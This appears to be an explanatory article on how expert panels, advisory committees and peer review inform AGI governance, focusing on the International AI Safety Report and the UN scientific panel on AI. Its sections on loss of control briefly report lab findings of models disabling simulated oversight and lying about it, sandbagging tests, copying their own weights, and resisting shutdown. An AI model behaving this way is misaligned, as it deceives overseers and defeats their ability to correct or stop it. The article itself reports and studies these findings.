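# Expert panels, advisory committees and peer review in AGI governance

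## What do expert panels, advisory committees and peer review do in AGI governance?

Expert panels, advisory committees and peer review are formal ways to bring specialist knowledge to people who make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence. These decision-makers include legislators, regulators, diplomats and AI company executives, and they often lack that knowledge themselves. The specialists may be machine-learning researchers, virologists, economists or lawyers. They weigh evidence, recommend a course of action, check documents or estimate how likely something is, but with few exceptions, other people decide whether to act on their work.

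Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Some people use it more loosely for any AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Because "most" and "almost all" are so far apart, two experts can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

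Lawmakers have mostly regulated general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are easier to identify than AGI. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that trains the most capable of these models is called a frontier developer. California's SB 53 defines the term as a developer that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one (Mayer Brown, 2025). A model qualifies as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, for models it treats as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that may arise from the most capable models. Both thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, which is a rough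 guide to how dangerous it is, so someone with technical knowledge still has to assess the danger.

### Why decision makers need outsiders

A few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Companies have some legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets and security. But withholding it can also hide bad practice, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists selective disclosure as one source of bias in the evidence that reaches policymakers. A ministry can't check a company's claims by building its own copy of a leading model, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep internal systems that are more capable than anything the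 public can use.

The science is also young. Developers cannot always predict what a model will do once trained, and researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Engineers in older safety-critical industries must often meet a numerical reliability threshold, but nobody can yet offer one for these models. Testing gives limited assurance because models can find shortcuts through benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and some can tell a test from real use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

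Evidence on the gravest risks is indirect. Researchers who want to know whether a model helps people make biological weapons cannot ask volunteers to make one. Running such a study, or even publishing it, may break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. So they use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and infer from the results how much the model would help with weapons. That inference takes expert judgement, and reasonable experts disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench useless rules if it acts early or leave the public exposed if it waits for proof.

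### The decisions at stake

There is no single desk on which all this advice lands. Frontier AI has no one centre of control, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026); several partly independent actors each hold a lever. The main decisions are these:

- Writing a law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024 and convened an expert working group, whose June 2025 report SB 53 sought to implement, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.
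- Enforcing a law. California's Attorney General can pursue civil penalties against developers who break SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains.
- Releasing a model. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability.
- Starting or pausing a training run. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development that posed unacceptable risks.
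- Negotiating between states. Published treaty proposals start regulating models anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold spread that diplomats could hardly narrow without technical help.

### Four jobs

Experts do four different things for these decision makers, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One job of these bodies is to assess evidence. In a scientific assessment, experts review and weigh existing research without doing new experiments. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), and each major assessment comes with a summary for policymakers. The IPCC aims to inform policy without prescribing it, so its authors describe what is relevant to a decision but don't recommend one. The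 International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI both assess evidence about AI.

Advising on a decision goes further, because the adviser recommends what to do, though someone else decides. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership. A government advisory committee has much the same relationship with a minister, except that its members usually come from outside government.

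Peer review is narrower than the work of a panel or committee. A peer reviewer checks whether the methods in someone else's work are sound and whether the conclusion follows. Journals and conferences use peer review for research papers, and a paper made public before such review is called a preprint. Reviewers can also assess a company's risk report, which describes the dangers of its models, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A reviewer can find a safety case unconvincing without having a view on whether the company should shut the project down.

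The remaining job is eliciting probabilities, in which an organiser puts the same precise question to many experts, collects their numbers by a fixed procedure and combines them. Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific forecasts in the 2026 edition of their report. Numbers reveal disagreement that a phrase like "serious risk" hides. But they contain no new evidence, and estimates based on the same thin literature are still guesses, even when many experts contribute.

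Unlike expert advice or peer review, a regulator's decision binds the company, and the regulator must be able to defend it in court. The EU comes closest to mixing the two because its Scientific Panel can send regulators a formal warning about a model, but the regulators still decide what to do next.

A commercial auditor, usually working for a fee, checks whether an organisation conforms to an existing standard or procedure. Unlike an expert reviewer, the auditor is not responsible for judging whether the standard is any good. Standards for frontier AI are underdeveloped, so a would-be auditor often ends up making the sort of judgement that belongs to an expert reviewer.

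When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments from the public and consider them before finishing the rule. This brings in plenty of evidence, but the agency has to weigh one submission against another, which is the work an expert panel exists to do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 such comments on 40 proposed AI regulations and requests for information. At equal length, a comment from a university cited 2.4 times as many sources as one from a business, and 41.9% of all citations to research were to preprints. Just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of the cases in which commenters cited their own organisation's work. It is also uncertain how much comments influence rules. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came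 with no change to the binding text. Expert panels and public consultation can be used together. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) invited public feedback on its draft through a form that asked, among other things, where respondents saw difficulty in reaching scientific consensus.

### Which expert can answer which question

Advice to consult experts is of little use unless it specifies which experts. For example, a company might have to decide whether to release a model that may help people make pathogens.

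AI safety researchers can say how a model performs in tests and how easily users get around its safeguards. They might report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, a result that Bengio and colleagues cite. But they cannot say whether an untrained person using that model could grow a virus.

Biosecurity specialists help judge how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. They know that most people fail at getting equipment, getting controlled materials, or acquiring the manual skill that written protocols don't convey. They also help run uplift studies, which compare people working with a model to people who have only the internet. Results so far are mixed. Earlier studies, with small and perhaps unrepresentative samples, found small effects or none, mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. A later study found substantial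 help on stand-in tasks. A virologist can tell whether a model's answer is correct, but not whether the model would give it to someone who phrased the request differently, or whether it did worse on the test than it could have.

Cybersecurity specialists can judge whether an outsider could steal the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Theft is a serious concern because anyone who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards. Biologists are again needed to judge how much harm the thief could then do in a laboratory.

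Social scientists can study how people use such systems and can spot a weak trial, such as one with twelve volunteers from the same department. Ethicists can set out who would carry the risk and who would lose if the company held the model back, because some of the same capabilities serve medical research. Neither group can estimate the probability of an attack. Lawyers can tell the company what it must disclose, what it might be liable for and whether its own tests are legal, but a lawful release can still be reckless. Policy experts can say which public body has the power to intervene.

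Even taken together, these answers don't settle what to do. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that shows why. A model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and he wants tests convincing enough to do it, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed treaties on advanced AI, would instead make developers produce positive evidence of safety. A model that passes the test would be released under the first rule and halted under the second. Experts can explain the consequences of each rule, but choosing between them means deciding how much risk the public should bear and for whose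 benefit, and scientific expertise gives nobody special authority over that decision.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The most common account of what makes expert advice good comes from research on the environment and development. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argues that efforts to connect science with action are more likely to work when the information is credible, salient and legitimate at once. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines these terms. Information is credible if its users think it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient if it bears on the choice they face and arrives in time. It is legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took account of different interests and views.

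The working paper introduces salience, credibility and legitimacy through a simple example. With one scientist and one decision maker, the concern is salience, because the scientist may answer a question nobody asked. When a second scientist disagrees with the first, credibility also matters, because the decision maker must work out whom to believe. When a second decision maker with different interests joins, legitimacy matters too, because people start to argue about who framed the problem and whose concerns counted.

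All three are judgements by an audience, so one government can accept a report that another rejects. Each must also reach a minimum level, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had little effect because its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that too few of the scientists came from those countries.

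Sometimes one change helps with all three tests. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, government scientists built it with peer review, and two local intermediaries kept the groups talking to each other. In several Texas districts without such links, managers were ready to limit pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents. Often, though, doing better on one test means doing worse on another. Experts ask more useful questions when officials are involved, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the answers. Excluding officials makes the science look less political, but it may then fail to address what they need to know. Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for the balance.

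The framework has been adopted in other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses it with quality and relevance in place of credibility and salience. Its support comes from case studies, and *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists communicate about eruptions, counts more than 30. These are decent evidence that the three attributes matter, but they only weakly indicate how much of each an AI panel needs.

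The trade-offs look severe for AI. Company engineers know the unpublished systems best, but putting them on a panel reduces trust in it. Careful review also takes time. The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, while the best AI models improve noticeably from month to month.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched one of the early proposals for an international expert body, a Commission on Frontier AI that would build scientific consensus on risks and opportunities. (Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which is relevant to judging the proposal's legitimacy.) They wanted broad geographic representation in its decision-making organs, a predominance of scientists in its working groups, and a buffer between the experts and the governments. They also saw that copying the IPCC might fail because research on the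 risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries drawing on 14,000 papers. Without a robust scientific discipline as a check, member states could nominate experts for political reasons. The more representative the commission, the harder it might find it to agree on anything scientifically meaningful. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but suggested that the pace of the technology might call for nimbler advisory panels with less institutional machinery and less political authority.

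## How is the International AI Safety Report written?

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the participating countries agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). His job was to bring together existing research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. The UK government published guiding principles for the report in February 2024 and said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired them. However, Bengio has the final say on the report, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each assessment line by line.

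### The editions so far

The original plan was for one report in two instalments, in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), came out on schedule in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. The full version, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), came out a few weeks late, in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, with contributions from 96 experts.

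In October 2025 the chair's office added a shorter format, the Key Update. A press release for the International AI Safety Report explained that the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report. The first Key Update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The International AI Safety Report (2025) announced the second, on risk management and technical safeguards, on 25 November.

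The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. The International AI Safety Report (2026) put the number of experts at over 100. This edition covers fewer topics than the first because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restricted it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, and presented the report as a complement to broader assessments such as the UN panel's.

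It is unclear whether there will be a third edition. In early 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until a suitable international home was agreed, and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. He was still chair in February 2026, but by early October nobody appears to have announced a permanent home or a date for another edition. Bengio has also taken on a similar role as co-chair of the UN panel. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded.

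### Who comments and who decides

The rules are in a short document, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Together with the account that Bengio and colleagues give of the 2026 edition, it implies this division of labour:

| Who | Work | Say over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Sets the scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, chairs the panel's meetings | Final decision, down to the wording |
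| Writing team: over 30 people, including two lead writers and three chapter leads | Drafts and revises | Decides jointly, under the chair |
| Secretariat, at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Runs recruitment, collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits | Advises the chair |
| Senior advisers | Support the writers and review the draft | Comment |
| Expert Advisory Panel: nominees of some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Meets at least twice per report and reviews drafts | Comment, and may have a dissent noted |
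| Companies and civil society groups | Review the draft | Comment |

The 2026 edition took about a year. Bengio had two advisers for a planning phase that ran from February to July 2025. The writers sent early drafts of their sections to outside specialists in each subject, then combined the sections into one draft for the panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups. They considered the comments and made changes where they thought it appropriate. The analysis draws on evidence published before December 2025, about two months before the report came out.

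Outside review has widened considerably since the interim report, in which Bengio and colleagues thanked five British organisations, none of them a company, for their comments. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI was not listed as a reviewer in 2025. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was listed in 2025 but not in 2026. Companies can tell the writers that they have misread a company document, but can't require them to change the text.

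The same goes for governments. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. A country's nominee can point out a missing study or a claim that goes further than its evidence, but has no right to strike out a finding because it embarrasses a minister. Nominees' comments also don't commit their governments to anything. This matters because several nominees are officials. In the 2025 edition, the American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the Emirati nominee at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. After publication, nominees are also tasked with promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*.

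Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report, and the 2024 rules give him alone the final decision on its content, so "full discretion" is a little less collective than it sounds. The secretariat has some less visible influence because it gathers the panel's comments, coordinates the edits that follow and advises Bengio on whom to recruit. Part of the secretariat is based in a government institute, but Bengio has written that the UK's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him.

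### What counts as evidence

The rules on evidence are deliberately loose. The UK government accepted that in such a fast-moving field not every source would be peer reviewed. Writers must cite only "high-quality" sources and acknowledge their limitations, but the rules don't define high quality. Writers can therefore cite preprints, as well as documents that companies write about their own products.

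The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside any reference that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half its authors at such a company. It lists 12 language systems as examples of general-purpose AI, and 11 of the references for them have an asterisk. Relying on company sources does little harm when the point is only that a model exists. It matters more for the claim that leading models can often tell a test from real use. For this the report cites outside evaluators, but also the system cards (documents that a company publishes about a new model's tests and behaviour) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Excluding such documents would be a mistake, because companies run many of the relevant tests before anyone else can use the model, but the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

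The asterisk helps readers spot this problem only where the interest is commercial. The 2026 edition also draws on research by the UK AI Security Institute into whether models could copy themselves to new computers. That reference has no asterisk, although the institute houses part of the secretariat. There is no sign that this distorted anything, but readers can't rely on the asterisks alone to find every tie between the report and its sources.

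### How the report records disagreement

The writers must say where experts agree, and where and why they don't. When members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and members who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules give this option only to panel members and offer nothing similar to writers, senior advisers or outside reviewers who disagree. It also comes late, when a dissenter can add a note but has little chance of changing the text.

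The interim report had a page headed "Differing views", but neither full edition lists such a page in its table of contents. The later panels may have agreed more, or the writers may have changed the text in response to objections. Readers would need the panel's comments to find out, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them.

The government wrote these procedures for the interim and first full reports and said they should be reviewed before any further reports came out. Up to July 2025, the change log on the UK government page recorded only a new list of panel members. The 2026 edition describes much the same process, but the only detailed public rules seem to be those from 2024.

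### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control is a good test of the report's writing process because experts disagree sharply about this risk and much of the evidence comes from experiments on models that companies built.

In the executive summary of the interim report, Bengio and colleagues list "society losing control over general-purpose AI" among risks that could emerge as capabilities advance, along with large-scale effects on jobs and AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks. They say researchers disagree about how likely these scenarios are because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well that will work and how fast the technology will advance. The section on loss of control is about three pages long.

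In January 2025 the section grew to about ten pages. A note added after writing ended on 5 December 2024 shows how much freedom Bengio has as chair. OpenAI had since announced that a new model, o3, did far better than previous models on several hard tests. In the note, published with the report, Bengio wrote in the first person and admitted that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach. He listed loss of control among the risks for which the results were relevant, but said there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their assessments.

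By 2026 the section had a formal definition and a structure. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their executive summary and glossary instead say "no clear path to regaining control", which differs slightly because control that is extremely costly to regain can still be regained. They set out three conditions for such a scenario. The systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, they need a propensity to use them that way, and people have to deploy them where they can do harm. The section covers only what they call active loss of control, a notion for which they cite the 2025 edition, and leaves out passive loss of control, in which people lose control by relying on AI too heavily.

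The section lists seven relevant capabilities, citing laboratory results for some and only defining others, such as theory of mind and persuasion. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. Some models scored lower than usual on tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. However, the section also reports that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and that agents lost track of long tasks. According to a note, the definitions of capabilities such as deception cover only a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about whether the system is conscious.

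The writers concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The executive summary says more bluntly that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though it adds in the same sentence that they are improving in relevant areas. Its paragraph on loss of control mentions that models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, but omits that some have disabled simulated oversight.

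The explanation of why experts disagree also changed. In 2024 it was largely about how society would respond. In 2026 it is about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some of the difference comes from comparing a summary of several risks with a section on one, but the newer explanation is more useful because researchers can test at least some of these things. The 2026 report cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. It doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view or a probability for either, so policymakers learn little more about how opinion divides than that it "varies greatly".

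### Is it better for one scientist to decide?

Giving the chair the last word makes the report faster and probably blunter. The interim version took six months from commission to publication, and no government could negotiate a finding out of it. A government also couldn't stop the report by staying out of it. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two reports. Bengio and colleagues list 29 nations in 2026, down from 30, without the United States, and the report was still published. When every government has to approve a text, one that has lost interest or turned hostile can hold it up.

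The drawback is that governments have not agreed to anything. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The publicity has not always been as clear. In November 2025 it described the International AI Safety Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". By February 2026 it described the report as backed by a panel with nominees from those countries and organisations, which is a weaker but more accurate claim.

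*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, describes one option in between. To gain political buy-in, it would have let an advisory council amend a UN panel's report by a two-thirds majority on each change, and approve the final version by the same majority if the council couldn't reach consensus. No single government could block such a report, but a large enough group could rewrite it. Under the Bletchley rules, the chair could keep a sentence even if every member of the panel objected to it.

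The chair's control of the report's scope may matter even more than his control of its wording. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, and the 2026 edition has none. Yet in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with Transformer, Bengio worried that too few people pay attention to how AI could help create monopolies or let politicians tighten their hold on power. There may be good reasons to leave the subject to others, but a government that cared about it had no vote on whether to include it.

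### Does it matter that the report recommends nothing?

The International AI Safety Report declines to recommend any policy, but it can probably still influence policy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed because it answered questions its readers weren't asking, and recommendations would not have fixed that. The 2026 edition of the AI report ends its sections on particular risks with a discussion of evidence gaps, possible mitigations and challenges for policymakers. In places it comes close to advice. One heading in the executive summary says that layering several approaches "offers more robust risk management", which a regulator would probably take to mean that a single safeguard is not enough.

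Neutrality also makes it easier for governments with opposed policies to nominate experts to the same panel, as China and the United States both did for the first two reports. Contributors remain free to give their own policy views elsewhere. Bengio told Transformer, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest. The report doesn't contain that claim, so an official who disagrees with him about treaties can still use its evidence.

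The objection is stronger when a government has to choose a number or a trigger. The writers say it is still hard to tell when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory. That is honest, but a legislator drafting such a rule still has to set a threshold. The writers could go further without recommending one, by setting out which existing models each of several possible thresholds would catch, what it would cost developers and what it would miss.

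## How does the United Nations' scientific panel on AI work?

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, none of whom has final authority, unlike the chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### The mandate

The UN General Assembly established the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which member states adopted without a vote on 26 August. The resolution requires the panel to produce one report a year summarising existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel may also produce thematic briefs, shorter papers on a single subject, when it thinks them necessary. Members serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates of their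 governments.

The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments, companies and others discuss what to do at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year and where the panel presents its report. The panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to governments' views.

Not every government has understood this division of labour. At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) on 19 June, the main bloc of developing countries asked whether the first report would include concrete recommendations, and China hoped that its recommendations would be actionable. India wanted the panel to avoid prescribing policy. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. At the report's launch on 1 July, according to an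 automatic United Nations transcript, he cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary as an example of what happens when facts and preferences mix. The comparison is slightly awkward because the IPCC doesn't prescribe policy either. Its wrangling arises because governments must approve the summary, which they don't have to do for the AI panel.

The panel's mandate also excludes military AI. In June 2025, a draft of the UN General Assembly resolution said only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. By mid-July, a new draft applied the limit to the panel's activities as well, and the final text kept that wording. Military and non-military uses are hard to separate for general-purpose models, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help an army or a criminal gang. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had not covered military applications,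 but that criminal and terrorist misuse was a different matter. The panel can therefore assess whether a gang could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, but not what an army could do with the same model.

The mandate is not permanent either. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel, in the session that begins in September 2027. By then the panel should have published only one full annual report. Although governments cannot edit the panel's reports, they can decline to renew its mandate, and the members will know that while they write.

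### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had asked for a recorded vote on the panel. The Assembly filled two posts on another UN body at the same meeting without a vote.

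The American representative said she objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. She objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but the UN's summary of her speech contains no complaint about any particular member. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest.

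The American objection applies more to the Dialogue than to the panel, which has no power to regulate anything. It also came late. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, although it demanded a vote on a different text that same morning. Two Americans sit on the panel, but it can't compel frontier developers to show it anything, and the government with the most leverage over those developers has rejected it.

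### Rules the members had to make

The resolution provides for two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. It also provides for working groups and informal consultation with outside experts. It does not specify how members should agree on a text, who should review it or how to record dissent. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on behalf of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. Developing countries had wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, which richer countries opposed. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* had proposed placing a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts, but the General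 Assembly adopted nothing like that council.

The members therefore worked out a procedure themselves in less than five months while also writing a report. Bengio and Ressa described the procedure to the General Assembly in June.

The panel chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. Members ranked the groups and joined those where they thought their expertise would be most useful. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. At a meeting in Madrid in April, members created an editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text, with at least one volunteer from each working group.

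Any member could challenge wording, add evidence or say they could not support a formulation. Each member then had time to read the whole report and give it a "go" or "no-go". A member who disagreed could not block publication but could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, which nobody chose to do.

Bengio has much less formal power on the UN panel than over the International AI Safety Report. The panel also seems to get less outside criticism of its drafts. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting people outside it, which suggests that it had no formal one for its first report.

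Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own bureaucracy. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that member states meant the panel's secretariat to handle only administration and logistics. They were also unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but in practice that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. According to a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the secretariat also gives "other substantive support" when the panel requests it. It does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval. But "substantive support" could mean anything from finding papers to drafting paragraphs. Ressa told the Assembly that support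 staff have clear and limited roles, but did not say what those roles are.

The United Kingdom has pressed for written rules. When the Assembly appointed the members in February, the UK urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. In June it asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs talked about how they handled disagreement but did not say at that session whether the methodology would be published.

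### The climate and biodiversity panels

Many people describe the panel as an IPCC for AI. The comparison is natural, but in its relations with governments the panel is closer to the International AI Safety Report. The IPCC has a plenary, a body in which all the member states sit, and so does its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The plenary adopts the rules on conflicts of interest, on decision-making and on how to prepare and approve reports. Oweke's account of the two bodies, set beside resolution 79/325 and the co-chairs' briefing, gives this comparison:

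| | IPCC and IPBES | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | A plenary of all member states | The 40 members, within the resolution |
| Who chooses the questions | Governments help to define them | The members |
| Who reviews drafts | Governments and outside experts | The members, who may consult others informally |
| Who approves the summary | Governments (at the IPCC, line by line) | The members, with no government approval |
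| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years at the IPCC, three at IPBES | One year, with briefs in between |

At the IPCC, outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Government delegations then go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, with the scientists present to make sure the changes stay consistent with the underlying report. Experts at both bodies remain responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the text.

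All this gives governments a stake in the result. A delegation that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it when negotiations begin. The long cycle also leaves time for thorough review. But Oweke notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and the cycle would be far too long for AI. An IPCC-style assessment that began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would appear in late 2028 at the earliest.

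To publish every year, the AI panel gives up governments' stake in its findings and some of the review. A government that dislikes a finding can truthfully reply that it never agreed to it. Giving up that stake looks like the right choice for now, because government endorsement is no use if the report arrives too late. The case for skipping outside review is much weaker. The International AI Safety Report gets comments from dozens of outsiders in a cycle of about a year, and they can catch mistakes without having a veto.

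### The Preliminary Report

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures through May. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

Its findings cover seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
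- Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- The economy
- Security, wider systems and the environment
- Human rights, information and democracy
- Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- Management, governance and reliability

The panel mainly warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow instructions, and it found some evidence that they already break them. In laboratory settings, systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

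Much of the report is about how unevenly AI is spread across countries. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in developing countries lags far behind. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The report also discusses AI's benefits at length. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In chemistry laboratories run by AI agents, the discovery of new materials has sped up more than tenfold.

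This range is wider than that of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which left out privacy, bias and environmental harm. The United Kingdom asked how the panel would avoid duplicating that report, and Ressa answered that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This saves work, but it means that a government that finds the same warning about AI capabilities in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations.

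### The briefs

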